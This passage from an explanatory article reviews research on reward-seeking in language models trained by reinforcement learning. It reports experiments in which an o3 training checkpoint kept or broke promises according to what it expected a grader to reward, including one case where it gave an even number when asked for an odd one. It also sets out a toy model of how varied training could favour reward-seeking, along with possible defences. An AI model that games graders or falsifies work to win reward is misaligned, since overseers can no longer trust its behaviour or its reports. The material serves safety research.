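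The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. They show that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because reading so much about honesty made the subject more prominent. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

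Some versions were open about what they were doing. One was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. It reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

These results come from a single run without safety training, so they don't establish how OpenAI's released o3 would behave. They also apply mainly to programming, where Højmark and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest because developers train so heavily on it. The strength of the trend varied across sets of tasks, and the two sets of documents may have differed in some unnoticed way. Most importantly for the question of wider coverage, the experiment compared earlier and later stages of one run, so it didn't test whether training on a greater variety of tasks makes a model more reward-seeking.

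### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy mathematical model to work out when training should favour reward-seeking over habits that earn high rewards without thought about reward. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

The idealised formula for reinforcement learning gives a simplified picture of why. Suppose a model can earn full marks in each environment either by using a habit that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. Suppose also that the local habit starts out 100 times as common as the general strategy. Training multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by e^L, where L is the amount of training the strategy has received.

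With one environment and a total of L = 8, both strategies receive all the training, so the local habit stays 100 times as common as the general strategy. With ten environments, each local habit receives only a tenth of the training, which multiplies its weight by e^0.8, or about 2.2. The general strategy still receives all of it, which multiplies its weight by e^8, or about 3,000, and makes it about 13 times as common as each local habit. This assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over completely to the others, which won't quite happen in real training.

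In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, too, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. The variety required forms a nearly straight line against the starting probability of reward-seeking on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor each time.

A toy model can't establish how strong this pressure is in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked the framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, against several reinforcement learning setups and models. It has a similar purpose to the Price equation that Soubki and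 colleagues derived a month earlier. Van der Weij and colleagues hope that measurements will give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and the hypothesis about variety could be one of these.

The argument about variety applies equally to good strategies that work everywhere, such as reading a request carefully and trying to fulfil it. If every grader rewarded exactly what its developers intended, honest effort would earn as much reward as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking does better only where graders make mistakes that a model can predict. Rubrics and AI judges probably make more of these mistakes than a proof checker does, so extending training to writing and judgement may add exploitable errors as well as variety.

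Adding more tasks won't necessarily correct this. Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson by training it on cases where that lesson fails. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what each new grader will reward also scores well on those cases, as Højmark and colleagues point out, so the training doesn't penalise its reward-seeking.

It is uncertain how common the problem will become. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and considers it "far from certain" that these motivations will arise. One possible defence is inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training instructions to permit the behaviour the reward encourages. A model that exploits a flawed test is then following its instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to disobey. Højmark and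 colleagues regard this as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects elsewhere.

The way companies combine skills in a model might also matter. Lambert describes a method, used for DeepSeek V4 among others, that trains a separate specialist model for each field and then trains one final model to learn from them all. If variety in training favours reward-seeking, narrower training should put each specialist under less pressure to seek reward, though the final model could still learn this behaviour from any specialist that had it.

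Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for reward-seeking during training as well as after release. Their method could also help interpret the broad improvement that Jagadeesh and colleagues found. A model may behave well in new fields because it has acquired beneficial traits or because it expects graders there to reward good behavior. Training two copies of the model on opposite accounts of what the grader wants would help distinguish these explanations.
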